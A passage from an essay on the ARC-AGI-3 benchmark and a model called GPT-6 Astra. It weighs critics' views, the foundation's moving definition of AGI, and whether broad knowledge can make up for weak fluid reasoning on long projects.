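A player of ARC-AGI-3 knows that there is a goal, that the same move in the same situation will always have the same effect, and that the game will signal success. Someone asked to improve morale in a hospital department can't rely on any of this. They have to decide what would count as better morale, and the staff may react differently to the same change on different days. They might not learn for a year whether morale has improved, and if it has, something else could have been responsible.

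The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, called Astra impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He felt vindicated that it built symbolic descriptions of the games, since he had argued for years that AI needs them. But he did not regard its score as proof of AGI. The key question for him was how robust this ability is. He suspected that Astra would do best in verifiable domains and have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

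Marcus published this view on the day of the release and stressed that it was very tentative. He also suggested a harder check, which consists of ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had bet on at the end of 2024. As far as Marcus knew in September, no AI had yet succeeded at any of them. One task is to master the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours. Astra's results are a large step towards that, but the 55 games share one screen format and one small set of controls.

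Melanie Mitchell, a co-author of *PotARCin*, has long raised a related concern, that a model can get the right answers without grasping an idea it can use elsewhere. In *PotARCin*, models often produced the correct grid for a puzzle but failed at least one other task that needed the same rule. Scores on the original games can't show whether a model has this problem, but researchers could run a similar check. After a model finished a level, they could reverse one key or make one kind of wall passable, then see whether the model changed only the affected part of its plan. A model with a good grasp of the game should need just a few extra moves.

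General tests give mixed evidence of how far Astra's gains extended beyond games. According to Pixel Magazine, Astra was clearly ahead of all other models on Epoch AI's index, which combines more than 50 tests. On the index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, which covers knowledge, code and reading, Astra scored 61 points, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and five fewer than Claude Fable 5.1. On ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, GPT-5.6 had scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7% under the Standard harness.

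The two numbers have two possible explanations. The improvement may be narrow and come from practice on similar games. Or fluid ability may have improved while knowledge stayed the same, in which case an index built partly on knowledge would hardly change. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to test models on several new kinds of unfamiliar task, none of them resembling the games.

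Research is a useful test of open-ended ability, and models' results on it are mixed. Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than the best human experts in *TasteVal*. But *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reports early evidence from a test called InnovationEval that AI cannot yet automate AI research. If that is right, it is evidence against step 2 as the main explanation. Models know AI research about as well as any domain, since it has an enormous published literature and many of its experiments produce a number that a program can check. A simple lack of domain knowledge is therefore unlikely to be what stops them from automating it. They might instead have trouble with very long projects, or with having new ideas.

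### A test that changes whenever a model passes it

When ARC-AGI-3 was still in preview, ARC Prize Foundation wrote that we could declare AGI once an artificial system "matches the learning efficiency of humans". The April paper says a system beats ARC-AGI-3 when it matches or exceeds human action efficiency on private games that are new to it. Astra did that in September, and the foundation moved on to planning its next test. To a sceptic, the standard for AGI seems to change whenever a system comes close to meeting it.

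The foundation's paper openly describes the gap between AI and people as "definitionally a moving target", which makes new versions of the test necessary. TBPN Digest (2026) summarises an interview in which Mike Knoop, a co-founder, described a plan for a new version each year up to the fifth, each measuring the largest remaining gap.

This practice has a good defence. If general intelligence covers a vast range of abilities, no single test can sample them all, and researchers learn most by looking where models are still weak. A driving examiner who has watched a learner park can fairly ask for a hill start next. Kamradt also insists that the foundation makes a falsifiable claim: people can do these problems and AI cannot, so we don't have AGI. Astra's results falsified the premise that AI cannot do them, at least with OpenAI's own settings. The conclusion could still be true, but it then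 needed a different argument.

ARC Prize deliberately looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, which affects how we should interpret the scores. If models could do 99% of the tasks that people find easy, the designers could build a test from the other 1%, and every model would score close to zero at launch. A very low score at launch therefore shows that a gap exists, but not how large it is compared with everything models can do.

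The approach needs a stopping rule. Chollet's 2024 report on o3 gave one: we'll know AGI has arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This rule can be either met or not met, and it doesn't depend on any particular version of the test. It is close to the second stage of Legg's proposal.

By that rule, failing ARC-AGI-4 would show that a model lacks human-level general intelligence only if ordinary people can do the tasks. The test is meant to measure the ability to come up with new ideas, and most people rarely have an idea that is new to everyone. If ordinary people can't do the tasks either, a model's failure would show only that it lacks something exceptional people have. The foundation can avoid this problem by asking for small inventions that most people can manage, such as finding a new use for an unfamiliar tool.

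The foundation has also relaxed its standards in the models' favour. In March, according to TBPN Digest, it limited each official run to $10,000 so that companies couldn't pass the test through sheer computation. ARC Prize lists costs of between $17,332 and $49,791 for Astra's runs, so even the cheapest was well above the original limit. The April paper also ruled out harnesses on the official leaderboard, but since September the foundation has reported scores with the companies' own settings. Both changes were defensible, and they make it hard to accuse the foundation of refusing to let models pass.

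### Could broad knowledge make the dependence harmless?

Even if step 2 is correct and models reason well only in domains where they have knowledge, this may matter little in practice because their knowledge is so broad. Nearly all paid work is in fields with textbooks, manuals and records, and companies can collect data for the rest. ARC Prize Foundation itself expects investment to extend automation first to domains where developers can assemble the data and the returns justify the cost. To most users, a model that depended on knowledge but had it in almost every domain would look the same as a generally intelligent one.

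This argument is strong when tasks are separate and routine. If 95% of the tasks in a job are familiar to a model, and it gets 98% of those and 20% of the rest right, its overall success rate is about 94%, which many employers would accept.

It works less well for long projects. If a project has 20 steps with the same mix, there is a 64% chance that at least one step is unfamiliar. If every step has to go right and nobody corrects mistakes, this small share of unfamiliar steps reduces the proportion of projects the model finishes from 67% to 30%. A model that could detect unfamiliar steps and ask for help could avoid many of these failures, so improving that ability may be worth nearly as much as expanding the model's knowledge.

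Some unfamiliar situations also matter far more than their share of working time suggests. In the first weeks of a new epidemic, doctors have no textbook on the disease and few reliable data, and what they know about similar diseases may mislead them, so they have to investigate and act at the same time. Models could help a great deal by drawing on existing knowledge of viruses, but nobody can collect training data on the new one in advance. How well a model copes then depends on how quickly it learns, the ability step 1 was meant to capture.
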